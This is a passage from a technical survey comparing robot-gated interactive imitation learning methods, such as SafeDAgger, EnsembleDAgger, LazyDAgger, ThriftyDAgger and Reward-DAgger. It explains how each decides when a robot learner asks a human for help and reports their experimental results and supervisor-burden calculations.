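Zhang and Cho used seven tracks for training and three for testing. Their expert was a program that knew the position and speed of every car, while the learner had only a camera image. Over three rounds, SafeDAgger added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 labeled examples. Ordinary DAgger queried the expert about up to 390,000 states per round, but Zhang and Cho trained it on random samples of the same sizes as SafeDAgger's. Both learners trained on the same number of labels, so the comparison tests whether the safety network picks more useful states than random sampling does.

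After the third round, SafeDAgger's driving network drove the test tracks perfectly by itself, while ordinary DAgger improved more slowly. Zhang and Cho suspect that the learner benefited from practicing on cases that were difficult for it at the time. Even the first network, cloned from the expert before any of these rounds, drove perfectly when the safety network could call the expert. The expert then drove 7.11% of the time on an empty track and 10.81% in traffic. These shares fell with each round of SafeDAgger, but much more slowly when the driving network was trained with ordinary DAgger.

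After the first recordings, though, the expert labels only the states where the safety network hands over control. If that network wrongly classifies a state as safe, neither network gets a label to correct it. The expert program could also take over instantly, which a person can't. Zhang and Cho tried one run in which the safety network predicted the discrepancy a second ahead, and saw a similar trend.

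### Doubt

Another problem is that the same discrepancy can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. Steering 0.05 too far to the right hardly matters on a wide road but may be fatal beside a wall. In the ask-or-act rule, the loss from a mistake varies by state while τ stays fixed. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) argued in *DropoutDAgger* that any single threshold must be too strict far from danger or too lax near it. They proposed also considering the learner's confidence.

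Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. If it stays on after training, the network gives a different action each time it processes the same input. These actions lie close together in states like those in the training data and spread out elsewhere. DropoutDAgger lets the learner act if enough of the sampled actions fall within a set distance of the expert's action.

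Suppose the expert would steer to 0.10. In a familiar state, five samples from the learner are 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11. In an unfamiliar state, they are −0.30, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. Both sets average 0.10, so a gate that compared only the average with the expert's action would let the learner act in both states. A gate that required 60% of the samples to be within 0.05 of the expert's action would let the learner act only in the familiar state, because all five samples qualify there and only two qualify in the unfamiliar state.

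Menda and colleagues tested DropoutDAgger on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional runner with six motors. When DropoutDAgger determined whether the learner or the expert acted, the combined system ran as well as the expert alone, and the learner improved about as fast as under other versions of DAgger. Adding noise to the learner's observations lowered training scores for the other methods that let the learner act, but not for DropoutDAgger. In a second task, a simulated car had to leave a room using very noisy distance readings. DropoutDAgger again kept training safe and produced the best learner.

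A year later, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, replaced dropout with an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. The learner acts only if

‖ā − a\*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ,

where ā is the ensemble's average action, a\* is the expert's action, and σ² is the variance of the actions across the ensemble. The first condition is the discrepancy rule and the second is the doubt rule. If the samples above came from five networks, the variance would be 0.00004 in the familiar state and 0.052 in the unfamiliar one, and a χ of 0.01 would separate them.

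Both methods were originally used to decide whose action to carry out, not to ask for help. In both sets of experiments, the expert was a program that supplied an action at every step, and Menda and colleagues state in both papers that they weren't trying to reduce queries. The discrepancy rule can't run without a\*. The researchers note that the expert needs to be queried only when doubt is low, but the expert takes over when doubt is high, so the combined rule needs the expert either way. The doubt rule alone uses only the learner's own networks. Later researchers turned it into a request for help by calling the human whenever σ² exceeds χ, and some newer comparisons use "EnsembleDAgger" to mean only this.

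Of the rule's two parts, doubt turned out to work better than discrepancy. The first test was a pendulum that the learner had to bring to rest at a target position. Its state consists of only an angle and a speed, so Menda and colleagues could map where each rule would let the learner act. They used ten networks and adjusted χ and τ so that both rules permitted the same share of the map. Under the doubt rule, the permitted states lay around those in the training data. Under the discrepancy rule, they were scattered, and some were in dangerous regions where the learner's action happened to match the expert's, which is no sign that the learner would cope with the next state. The discrepancy rule also rarely let the learner stray from the expert's path, so the learner gained little more from the new data than it would have from plain cloning.

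Menda and colleagues then fixed the thresholds in advance and repeated the experiment 30 times. They counted a failure whenever the pendulum left the region from which the expert could still bring it to the target. With χ = 0.001, the doubt rule had no failures in any of six rounds, and the learner improved faster than under either setting of the discrepancy rule. The discrepancy rule had failures at both settings, and tightening τ from 0.1 to 0.05 made them rarer but slowed learning.

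The HalfCheetah experiment used five networks, seven rounds of training, and five settings of each rule. For the same loss in the combined system's score, the doubt rule produced a better learner. Using both rules together was always more cautious than using either alone, and at one setting it also produced a slightly better learner than the doubt rule alone.

### Familiar places can be dangerous

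The doubt rule assumes that experts keep their distance from danger, so that states unlike the demonstrations are more likely to be close to failure. This is reasonable for a driver who stays in the middle of the lane. Menda and colleagues point out that it fails at bottlenecks, where the expert must pass close to failure to reach the goal. When someone threads a needle, for example, every demonstration goes through the eye, so the learner has plenty of examples there. Its networks agree closely even though a millimeter's error ruins the attempt.

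Oh and Matsubara (2024), in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, tested the doubt rule on tasks of this kind. In a simulation, a small disk had to pass through two gaps, 3 cm and 1.5 cm wide, without touching the walls. With the doubt rule determining when the learner asked for help, only 73% of the training runs succeeded, even though an expert was available throughout. The learner asked for help when it had drifted away from the demonstrations, but not when it was inside the gaps.

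Their solution uses the fact that people slow down in tight places. A network learns the mean μ and standard deviation σ_v of the demonstrator's speed in each state, and the gate calls the human when

risk(s) = σ²(s) / (μ(s) + σ_v(s))

exceeds a threshold. If the demonstrator's speed in a gap is a fifth of what it is in the open, and varies a fifth as much, the same doubt counts five times as heavily there. In effect, slowness stands in for the loss from a mistake, which the doubt rule leaves out. With this gate, 96% of the training runs succeeded. Once trained, the two learners did about equally well by themselves (96% for the doubt rule and 100% for the new gate, not a statistically significant difference), so in this simulation the missed calls made training more dangerous but did little harm to the final policy.

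The doubt rule performed much worse than the speed-based gate on a real robot arm. Four people with experience in robotics taught the arm to reach for a shaft between obstacles and to thread a ring onto a peg with 2 mm of clearance. With the doubt rule, about 41% of training runs succeeded on the reaching task and about 40% on the ring task, compared with 100% on both for the speed-based gate. In tests without help, the final policies succeeded 42.5% and 55% of the time, again compared with 100%. Oh and Matsubara explain that collisions ended so many runs early that the robot had too few examples of the later part of each task.

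The speed-based gate got these results with fewer interventions than the doubt rule, averaging 10.5 on the first task and 16 on the second, compared with 16.5 and 20.3. The study was small, however, and Oh and Matsubara acknowledge that the method depends on demonstrators slowing down. A person who rushes through narrow gaps would give it misleading data. ThriftyDAgger, another answer to the bottleneck problem, estimates the chance of failure directly.

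The doubt rule can also go wrong in open traffic. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, plotted an ensemble's variance during two simulated drives. In one, the car ahead suddenly turned right and the supervisor wanted to step in, but the variance stayed below the threshold. In the other, the variance rose above the threshold on a curve the learner could already handle. Part of the problem is that low variance shows only that the networks agree, and they can all agree on the wrong action.

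### Fewer, longer interventions

Even if a gate calls the human at the right moments, it may hand control back too soon and have to call again. Someone who supervises a robot alongside other work has to stop what they are doing, take the controls, and find out what is going on before they can help. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, included this in a formula for the burden on the human:

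B = L × C + D

C is the number of context switches, counted in both directions, and D is the number of actions the human takes. L is the time one switch takes, in units of one action. (This is not the earlier L, which stood for the loss from a mistake.) Suppose a person intervenes 10 times for 2 actions each. That makes 20 switches and 20 actions, so the burden is 20L + 20. If the person instead intervenes twice for 10 actions each, the burden is 4L + 20. If L is 5, the burdens are 120 and 40.

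SafeDAgger tends toward the first pattern. Its safety network decides both when to call the human and when to return control to the robot, so control goes back and forth if the network's prediction hovers around the threshold. LazyDAgger calls the human in the same way but uses a different test to end the intervention. During an intervention, the robot can observe the human's action and compare it with the one it would have taken, so it no longer needs a prediction. It takes back control only when the true discrepancy between the two actions falls below a second, lower threshold. The gap between the two thresholds avoids rapid switching, as in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20.

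For example, suppose the predictions are accurate, the threshold for calling the human is 10, and the discrepancy over seven steps is 9, 11, 9, 12, 8, 6 and 4, after which it stays low. With a single threshold, the human acts at the second and fourth steps, which requires four switches and gives a burden of 4L + 2. With a release threshold of 5, the human takes over at the second step and keeps control through the seventh, for a burden of 2L + 6. Adding the release threshold therefore reduces the burden if a switch takes longer than two actions.

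LazyDAgger's other change is to add random noise to the human's actions during training. This pushes the robot into nearby states that the human wouldn't have visited, and the human's corrections there become training data.

Hoque and colleagues first compared the methods on three simulated bodies, HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant, with a program as the supervisor. LazyDAgger needed 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger, respectively, and its policies matched or beat those of every other method. They also calculated how long a switch must take, L, for LazyDAgger to burden the supervisor less. On HalfCheetah it did so at any L, but L had to exceed 4.3 on Walker2D and 7.6 on Ant. SafeDAgger demanded little of the supervisor on Ant, but it collected too little help there to match the other methods' performance.

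In a more realistic test, a robot had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align its corners, and fold it into a triangle. It learned from 20 demonstrations and then made ten attempts with each gate, without learning any further. A person helped by clicking and dragging on an image of the cloth.

| | No gate (clone alone) | SafeDAgger's gate | LazyDAgger's gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
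| Context switches | none | 53 | 21 |
| Human actions | none | 34 | 43 |
| Robot actions | 119 | 108 | 47 |

The human's burden is 53L + 34 with SafeDAgger's gate and 21L + 43 with LazyDAgger's, where L is the time a switch takes relative to one action. LazyDAgger's burden is therefore lower when L is above about 0.28. In five of the eight failures with SafeDAgger's gate, the robot was still making slow progress when it used up its 15 actions. In the other three, and in both of LazyDAgger's failures, the gate didn't call the human although the true discrepancy was high. LazyDAgger changes how interventions end, so it doesn't address these missed calls.

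The second threshold's contribution is less clear. In the cloth-folding test, the thresholds for calling and releasing the human were equal and no noise was added, so the whole improvement came from using the true discrepancy to end interventions. The two thresholds were also equal in a simulated smoothing task, where LazyDAgger reached similar results to SafeDAgger with fewer switches but more human actions. On the three simulated bodies, the release threshold was lower by a factor of two or ten. Removing the true discrepancy or the noise made the policies worse there, except that Walker2D did about as well without the true discrepancy. Varying the release threshold had a smaller effect. Hoque and colleagues also note that each new pair of thresholds requires another training run, which takes more of the supervisor's time.

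A later paper, *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024), compared how often LazyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger switched in three tasks, with programs as experts. Its version of LazyDAgger used the true discrepancy both to call the expert and to release it, and its version of EnsembleDAgger used both of that method's rules. LazyDAgger switched far less often than EnsembleDAgger on HalfCheetah (312 times against 1,452) and in a maze (1,238 against 2,871), but more often in a racing game (3,437 against 2,785).

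RND-DAgger does not compare actions. It calls the expert in unfamiliar states and returns control to the learner only after the state has been familiar for a set number of steps in a row. In its authors' tests on a racing game, it needed only 368 switches and drove about as well as the other methods. In the maze, it switched about as often as LazyDAgger but reached the goal in 72% of tests, compared with 58% for LazyDAgger. On HalfCheetah, it made more than twice as many switches as LazyDAgger.

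Biré and colleagues avoided comparing actions for a practical reason. People often choose different actions in the same state, so the "true" discrepancy can be large even when the robot's action is fine. Gates that need the expert's action at every step also make a person steer a car that doesn't fully respond, as DAgger does. When Biré and colleagues tried this with a human player in the racing game, it felt so unnatural that they compared RND-DAgger only with a human-gated method. The two performed about equally well with similar numbers of demonstrations, but RND-DAgger took much less of the player's time because nobody had to watch the car between interventions.

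### What newer gates change

Cai and colleagues' gate, AIM, is closely based on SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger. It asks for help when it predicts that the learner's action will differ from the expert's, and it ends the intervention when the actual difference is small. Its network learns to give a value of −1 to the expert's actions and +1 to any learner action that is too far from the expert's. It then spreads these values to earlier states, so the value can rise before the mistake happens. As the learner improves, fewer of its actions get a +1, so AIM asks for help less often.

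In a driving simulator, with 2,000 steps of expert help, AIM's learner succeeded in 82% of test drives, compared with 84% for the expert and 60% for a learner using the doubt rule. When Cai and colleagues removed the part that spreads values to earlier states, AIM's success rate fell to 57%, so most of its advantage seems to come from looking ahead. The expert in these tests was a trained network that always answered immediately.

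A sudden change of control can be a hazard in itself. If a robot is balancing or moving fast, a jump from its own action to the human's may knock it over, and a person who has just received the controls will usually react late. Kobayashi (2026), in *CubeDAgger*, therefore makes three changes to EnsembleDAgger:

- **The spread of the ensemble.** The variance of an ensemble has no natural scale, which makes χ hard to choose. CubeDAgger's training pushes every network to within a set distance of the expert's action, but it also keeps them from all matching it exactly, since there would then be no disagreement left to measure.
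- **Blending.** The robot carries out a mixture of the networks' actions and the human's. The human's action gets more weight the further it is from the ensemble's.
- **Smoother noise.** The random noise added to the learner's actions changes gradually, so the robot drifts instead of shaking.

In three simulated tasks, CubeDAgger's policies coped better with random disturbances than those from EnsembleDAgger with a loose discrepancy limit, and performance dropped less during training. Kobayashi then had a person teach a four-legged robot to scoop up three balls with a net. Under EnsembleDAgger, the robot kept control early on while making wrong movements. The operator had to exaggerate their movements to get control back, and the sudden switches drove the robot into walls. A version of CubeDAgger with ordinary noise shook the camera image enough to make the operator motion sick. Kobayashi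 gave up on both methods after one trial each. With the full version of CubeDAgger, the operator completed three 30-minute trials, and the resulting policies collected all three balls in 8 of 15 tests.

CubeDAgger doesn't reduce the number of queries, because the human has to act at every step. The number of switches in Hoque and colleagues' formula is zero, but the human supplies 1,800 actions in each one-minute episode. The method suits short training sessions with a robot that can't safely pause, but it doesn't help someone who wants to supervise several robots at once.

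That person must also keep the gate up to date. Discrepancy and doubt both depend on the current policy, so a threshold that worked before a round of training may be wrong after it. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) found that several recent gates needed recalibration or retraining after every update. In simulation, they collected 50 extra runs per round to do this. On a real robot they could collect only 20, which made calibration so unstable that they left those gates out of the comparison. Their own gate does not depend on the policy. It estimates from camera images how far the task has progressed and calls the human when progress stalls or reverses.

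## Asking for help when the task is likely to fail

A robot that asks for help only when it is uncertain misses bottlenecks, because it can still fail often in a familiar state. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) keeps uncertainty as one reason to call a human and adds a second, risk, which is the estimated chance that the robot will fail the task from its current state.

The risk of failure is closer to the quantity used in the ask-or-act rule than discrepancy or doubt is. If the human always succeeds, the robot should ask whenever this risk exceeds the penalty for a request divided by the loss from a failure, but the risk is hard to estimate.

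### Two reasons to call

ThriftyDAgger measures uncertainty, which Hoque and colleagues call novelty, in much the same way as EnsembleDAgger. It uses five networks and averages the variance of their predictions over the parts of the action, such as moving the hand and turning the wrist.

For risk, another network estimates Q(s, a), the chance of eventual success if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy π. Its training target is 1 if s already counts as a success, and otherwise

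γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

where s′ is the next state and γ is slightly less than 1. The risk is then

risk(s) = 1 − Q(s, π(s)).

In the experiments γ was 0.9999, so a success 100 steps away still counts for 0.99. Training the network requires only a way to recognize success, not a designed reward. Because each estimate moves toward the estimate for the next state, information about success spreads backward from the goal. If a robot threading a ring over a peg succeeds in three out of ten attempts from a state where the ring is wedged against the peg, Q for that state should approach 0.3 and the risk 0.7, however familiar the state is.

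The gate calls the human if either doubt or risk is above its threshold. It returns control only when the true discrepancy is small, as in LazyDAgger, and the risk is below a second, lower threshold.

The risk network is unreliable in states unlike its training data, but in those states the doubt rule should already have triggered a request for help. Gao and colleagues note that the method's effectiveness depends on the accuracy of both the doubt and risk estimates. The risk estimate also goes out of date as the policy changes, so in the main experiment they ran ten test episodes with the latest policy every 2,000 steps to refresh it.

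### Setting a request rate

Someone using EnsembleDAgger has to guess what variance is too high. With ThriftyDAgger, the supervisor instead chooses the share of time steps at which the robot should ask for help. If that share is 1%, the gate sets the doubt threshold at the 99th percentile of doubt over the states the robot has visited, and does the same for risk. It recalculates the thresholds after every episode. Its thresholds for returning control to the robot are the median risk and the average discrepancy.

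However, each signal has its own 1% budget, so the total can approach 2%. In the ring-and-peg experiment, doubt triggered requests at a rate of 1.15% and risk at 0.79%, for a total of 1.94%. Hoque and colleagues describe each rate as approximately within the budget. A supervisor who wants 1% in total would have to set the rate nearer 0.5%.

A request rate also doesn't limit the human's work, because it doesn't restrict how long an intervention lasts. It doesn't depend on how much help the robot needs, either. On a task of 100 steps, a rate of 1% means about one request per attempt. A robot that fails at three different points needs more than that, while one that has mastered the task needs fewer. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the rate could vary. For instance, it could be lower at night or after training.

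### Threading a ring

The ring-and-peg task has two bottlenecks, grasping the ring and placing it over the peg. A simulated arm started from 30 demonstrations, and each method then trained for 10,000 time steps with a person demonstrating by keyboard. The comparison included HG-DAgger, a human-gated method.

After training, each robot made 100 attempts without help. ThriftyDAgger's robot succeeded 73 times, HG-DAgger's 57, LazyDAgger's 48 and SafeDAgger's 24. A clone trained on 45 demonstrations and no interventions also succeeded 24 times. Removing either the doubt measure or the risk measure from ThriftyDAgger reduced its successes to 49. When the trained robots could get help, ThriftyDAgger's and HG-DAgger's each succeeded in all 20 attempts, compared with 17 for SafeDAgger's and 11 for LazyDAgger's.

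Surprisingly, the robot's gate did better than a person who knew the task. Hoque and colleagues conclude that its requests were as informative as the interventions the person chose. But although the methods had equal numbers of time steps, the demonstrator supplied 4,153 actions during ThriftyDAgger's training, compared with 1,705 for HG-DAgger, 1,540 for SafeDAgger and 996 for LazyDAgger. Some of ThriftyDAgger's advantage may come from having more examples. That probably isn't the whole explanation, since the version that did not use doubt got 2,555 actions, more than HG-DAgger, and still did worse.

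The results were less favorable to ThriftyDAgger on a second simulated task, stacking one block on another. Its robot succeeded in 52 of 100 attempts, compared with 56 for HG-DAgger, although ThriftyDAgger again used more human actions. LazyDAgger succeeded in 40 and SafeDAgger in 3. Both of ThriftyDAgger's signals still helped, as its successes fell to 31 without the risk signal and to 8 without the doubt signal.

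### How much a handover must cost

ThriftyDAgger calls the human rarely, but each intervention is long. In the ring task, an intervention lasted about 50 actions, compared with about 14 under HG-DAgger. One likely reason is that the human keeps control until the risk falls below its median. Whether fewer, longer interventions reduce the human's overall burden depends on how much time each handover takes. The table applies LazyDAgger's burden formula to the average successful training episode, but defines L as the time lost in switching from robot to human and back, so each intervention counts once.

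| | Interventions | Human actions (burden at L = 0) | Burden at L = 10 | Burden at L = 40 | Burden at L = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 58.7 | 175.4 | 253.2 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 27.8 | 71.6 | 100.8 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 35.2 | 79.9 | 109.7 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 52.4 | 78.8 | 96.4 |

If handovers add no burden, ThriftyDAgger is the most burdensome of the four. It becomes less burdensome than SafeDAgger once a round trip adds as much burden as about 8 steps, than HG-DAgger at about 38, and than LazyDAgger at about 52. These break-even points are calculated from the reported means, not measured. In a later test with the same task, people took about two seconds per action, so the break-even points are roughly 16, 76 and 105 seconds. A person called away from other work could easily lose 16 seconds, but is less likely to lose 105 every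 time unless the work takes real concentration.

The means also leave out failed episodes. Using totals from all of training raises the break-even point to about 10 steps for SafeDAgger and 61 for HG-DAgger. There is no break-even point for LazyDAgger, because it made 82 interventions to ThriftyDAgger's 84, so it is less burdensome at any L. However, ThriftyDAgger completed 76 of 86 training episodes with that help, compared with 37 of 67 for LazyDAgger.

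More importantly, the comparison with HG-DAgger leaves out the effort of its supervisor, who has to watch the robot constantly. The average successful episode included 97.1 robot actions to monitor. If watching an action is at least a quarter as tiring as performing one, ThriftyDAgger is less burdensome even if handovers take no effort.

### One person and three robots

The strongest evidence for ThriftyDAgger comes from a study in which ten participants each supervised three simulated robots on the ring task. With the robot-gated methods, participants played a card-matching memory game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. If several robots needed help, the robots waited in a queue. With HG-DAgger, participants watched all three robots and did not play the game. Each participant used every method for 350 time steps.

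| Average per participant | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198.0 | 234.1 | 219.5 | 179.4 |
| Seconds spent controlling robots | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |
| Robot tasks completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Pairs of cards found | no game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger had the fewest interventions and the fewest human actions, so here it was the least burdensome at any value of L. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks and the participants found 58% more pairs than with LazyDAgger. Participants reported less mental demand and frustration with ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger than with the other two methods. They found keeping track of three robots cumbersome under HG-DAgger, and felt that SafeDAgger's robots kept asking for help in nearly the same state.

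Hoque and colleagues also tested the method on a real surgical robot that had to lay a cable in a figure eight around four pegs, using only small camera images. The robot started from 25 demonstrations and trained for 1,500 time steps. Without help, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts, HG-DAgger's in 10 and a behavior-cloned policy in none. The demonstrator made fewer interventions under ThriftyDAgger than under HG-DAgger (27 against 31) but more actions (347 against 301). The test shows that the gate can work from images on a physical robot, but a difference of two successes in 15 attempts is too small to show that it beats a person's judgment of when to intervene.

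### Ranking a fleet

With many robots and few people, a gate has to decide whom to help first. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, studied this problem with 100 simulated robots and ten supervisors. At each step, the system gives every robot a priority score and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. To compare scoring rules, they introduced return on human effort:

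return = (M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time),

where M is the number of people and N the number of robots. In their experiments the reward was 1 for each completed task, so the measure is roughly the number of tasks completed per unit of human time. If one rule gets 90 tasks done with 30 units of help and another gets 60 done with 10, the second has nearly twice the return, although it gets less done.

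Their own rule defines risk differently from ThriftyDAgger, as the chance of a fault that a person must fix by hand, such as a robot falling over. It sends help first to robots that already have such a fault, then to those with the highest uncertainty, and then to those at risk of a fault. But early in training it leaves stuck robots idle, so that supervisors spend their time teaching instead of resetting robots that will soon get stuck again. This rule achieved a higher return than the others in all three simulated environments, by as much as 8.8 times.

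ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate requires a goal to reach, so the researchers could test a fleet version of it in only one environment, where a robot hand had to turn a cube. It did worse than their own rule there, though by a smaller margin than the other rules did in other environments. The simulation also assumed that people could switch between robots instantly, so ThriftyDAgger's main advantage, fewer handovers, had no benefit.

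The new rule's lead was small in the test with four real robot arms and two human supervisors. The researchers suggest one possible reason: people often pick one of several equally good actions. A robot that learned from them may be uncertain which action to take, even though any of them would work.

### When several actions are right

Suppose a robot can go around an obstacle clockwise or counterclockwise, and its demonstrations include both routes. Where the routes split, some networks in an ensemble predict a move to the left and others a move to the right. The variance is high, so the doubt rule triggers a request for help, even though the robot has learned two good routes. Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024) built the gate in *Diff-DAgger* to solve this problem.

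Their gate is for diffusion policies, which generate a sequence of movements by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. During training, the network sees demonstrated movements with noise added and learns to estimate how the noise changed them. The gate adds noise to the movements the robot has just planned and measures the network's error on the same task. The error is low if the planned movements resemble the demonstrations, whether clockwise or counterclockwise. If it is above a high percentile (usually the 99th) of the errors on the training data, the state is probably unfamiliar. In most tasks, the robot asks for help only after two plans in a row exceed this threshold.

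In one simulated test, a robot had to push a T-shaped block into position after learning from two experts who turned it in opposite directions. Diff-DAgger asked for help in all the attempts that would have failed, ThriftyDAgger in 58% of them, and a gate based only on doubt in 29%. Diff-DAgger also asked in about half the attempts that would have succeeded. Lee and colleagues consider asking unnecessarily the lesser error because it still yields a demonstration, while failing to ask when help is needed lets the robot wander into irrelevant states.

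The new gate also produced better policies. When policies used camera images to plug in a charger in simulation, the final ones succeeded 84% of the time with Diff-DAgger and 47% with ThriftyDAgger, given the same number of demonstrations. A single policy also takes less time to train than an ensemble. Diff-DAgger beat cloning on two real-robot tasks, but Lee and colleagues did not test ThriftyDAgger on those tasks.

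### Imitating the supervisor's interventions

Cai and colleagues, who developed AIM, have another objection to ThriftyDAgger. They argue that a fixed uncertainty threshold makes the robot keep asking for help in situations it has mastered, yet fail to ask when danger arises suddenly.

AIM instead trains a network to imitate the supervisor's rule for stepping in. The expert watches only the first two drives and takes over when the learner's action is too far from what the expert would do. AIM first trains the network on recordings of those drives. After that, the learner drives unsupervised and calls the expert when the network's value for the learner's next action is above the 95th percentile of the values for states the learner has visited.

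Cai and colleagues illustrate the difference on a simulated straight road with traffic cones and one roadblock. After 2,000 training steps, AIM's learner asked for help only near these obstacles, and after 4,000 it no longer asked. ThriftyDAgger's learner asked almost continuously along the road during the first 2,000 steps and still asked near the obstacles after 4,000.

The more important difference between ThriftyDAgger and AIM is what their gates measure. AIM's signal falls when the learner starts to act like the expert, while ThriftyDAgger's ensemble can go on disagreeing about actions that are all good enough. Fixed thresholds alone can't be the explanation, because Cai and colleagues' version of ThriftyDAgger updated its thresholds throughout training. It fixed only the percentiles (the 95th for doubt and the 99th for risk), and AIM uses a fixed percentile too.

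In the MetaDrive driving simulator, AIM's learner succeeded in 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger's and 61% for HG-DAgger's. The expert controlled the car for slightly more of the training steps under AIM than under ThriftyDAgger (24% versus 21%), so AIM seems to have asked at better moments. In MiniGrid, where an agent must find its way through a series of rooms and doors, AIM succeeded in 63% of tests with about 400 expert actions, while ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 42% with 2,000.

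The comparison with HG-DAgger is harder to interpret. Each method could use 2,000 steps of the expert's time, and for HG-DAgger this included the time spent watching. Its learner therefore received only about 900 expert actions in MetaDrive, less than half as many as AIM's learner, and about 200 in MiniGrid, where it succeeded in 20% of tests. This is a fair way to compare the methods by expert time, but it doesn't show that HG-DAgger's learner gained less from each expert action.

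Cai and colleagues used trained neural networks as the experts in both tasks because experiments with people are slow and vary a lot between trials. But this means AIM learned to imitate a supervisor that followed a simple programmed rule.

People may instead step in when a robot stops making progress. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote-controlled robots tended to do this while supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of their corrections. A gate that treats every difference from the human as the robot's mistake would often be wrong with supervisors like these.

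### Watching for stalled progress

Reward-DAgger's gate calls for help in much the same circumstances as those eight people. Its estimates of progress, from 0 to 1, come from an existing vision-language model trained on many robot tasks, which Li and colleagues gave the written instruction along with the camera images. The gate applies two tests to these estimates:

- **A drop.** Over the last 75 steps, progress has fallen almost steadily and is at least 0.05 below its highest point in that period.
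- **A stall.** Over the last 225 steps, progress shows no upward trend.

The drop test triggers a request for help if, for example, a block slips from the gripper and the progress estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The stall test does so if the robot keeps missing its grasp while the estimate fluctuates around 0.3. The gate measures the trend by the rank correlation between estimated progress and time, which is 1 for a steady rise and −1 for a steady fall. The drop test requires a correlation below −0.9, and the stall test requires one below 0.

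Li and colleagues first tested how well the gate distinguished failing attempts from successful ones in four simulated tasks. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed attempts in which the gate calls for help and the share of successful attempts in which it doesn't. At its most accurate settings, the gate scored at least 0.96 on every task, higher than ThriftyDAgger, Diff-DAgger and three other gates.

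To reach an accuracy of 0.95, the gate had to wait, on average, until 30% to 45% of the time allowed for an attempt had passed. It could reach 0.80 after about 20%. These figures don't measure how long the gate took to detect a failure, because the researchers didn't mark when each failure began.

The settings also carried over to new tasks when Li and colleagues tuned them on several tasks at once. Settings tuned on a single task sometimes did badly on others. Settings tuned on four simulated tasks gave accuracy on two other tasks within about 1.3 percentage points of what tuning on those two would have given.

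They then used the same settings on a real robot arm with a large pretrained policy and a human demonstrator. The tasks were stacking a block, putting a marker in a cup, moving a slice of bread from a toaster to a bowl, and taking two objects out of a basket. After each round of training, they tested the policy in 20 attempts without help. The table shows the success rates after two rounds.

| Task | Before training | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
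|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a block | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Marker into cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Bread into bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty the basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

ThriftyDAgger did best on the bread task, but by only one success in 20 attempts. Across all four tasks, Reward-DAgger's policies succeeded in 51 of 80 attempts, Diff-DAgger's in 44 and ThriftyDAgger's in 42, compared with 39 before any training. Li and colleagues saw the two older gates often trigger requests for help during attempts that were going well, especially in early rounds. The test did not cover ThriftyDAgger's rule for returning control, because once the human took over, they kept control until the end of the episode.

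Reward-DAgger also had the highest return on human effort in most of the real-robot comparisons, but Li and colleagues define this measure differently from *Fleet-DAgger*. They divide the combined success rate of robot and human by 1 plus the share of episodes in which the human takes over. A robot that never asks and succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.6, the same as a robot that asks in half its episodes and, with that help, succeeds in 90% of them (0.9/1.5). Someone who minds failures more than interruptions would prefer the second robot. On the real robot, the scores also depend on a person's judgment of whether the task could still have been rescued when the gate fired.

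### Asking before it is too late

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their gate reacts only after something has gone wrong. A robot may miss a grasp repeatedly for several seconds before the gate detects a stall. This delay is acceptable when the robot is handling a slice of bread, but not when the first mistake is dangerous or hard to undo. They suggest adding a model that predicts the results of the robot's actions, so the robot could ask for help before it fails.

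Training on many late corrections may also teach the robot to make recovery movements, such as backing away from the object, when nothing is wrong. When the human takes over after a mistake, the correction begins with these movements. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator a headset that displays the robot's planned path in the workspace, so that the operator could step in before an error. Policies trained on these early corrections made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements as policies trained on late ones.

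With five corrected episodes per condition on a real robot, the method raised the average success rate of a diffusion policy to 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. Besides the earlier timing, the method also trained the policy to prefer the human's correction over its own rejected plan. Recoveries can be useful too, as Lee and colleagues noticed that a robot trained with Diff-DAgger would try again after failing to stack a cube, which they considered an improvement over ordinary cloning.

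A person still has to watch the planned path, so this is human gating. Among the robot-gated methods, ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate and AIM's spreading of values to earlier states can both warn of a mistake before it happens, if their predictions are right. A progress gate lacks this early warning, but its signal doesn't need retraining each time the policy changes.

### Whether help would help

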